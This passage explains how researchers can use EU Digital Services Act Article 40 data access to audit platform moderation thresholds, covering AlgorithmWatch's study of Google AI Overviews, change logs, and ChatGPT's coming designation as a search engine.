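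Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using Article 40(4) access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for data, so Weller's account is probably right.

Researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing exactly what a platform holds, and Bruns reports that the catalogues meant to help them are still superficial. For a threshold audit, the most useful request would be for a random sample of decisions, including cases where the platform took no action, with their scores and the cut-off in force at the time. Researchers have also asked for data from platforms' own randomised tests of new features. If a platform had tested two cut-offs in this way, its records would give auditors the clean comparison they lack when an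 operator changes everything at once. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, platforms must supply change logs with the data they hand over. These logs could help auditors date a change in a filter if they cover its settings.

ChatGPT, designated as a search engine, comes under Article 40 in January 2027. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it is the first AI chatbot with such a designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that OpenAI must also assess risks from the chat function, because it is a system related to search. If regulators reject that argument, researchers may be unable to get records of refusals in ordinary conversations.
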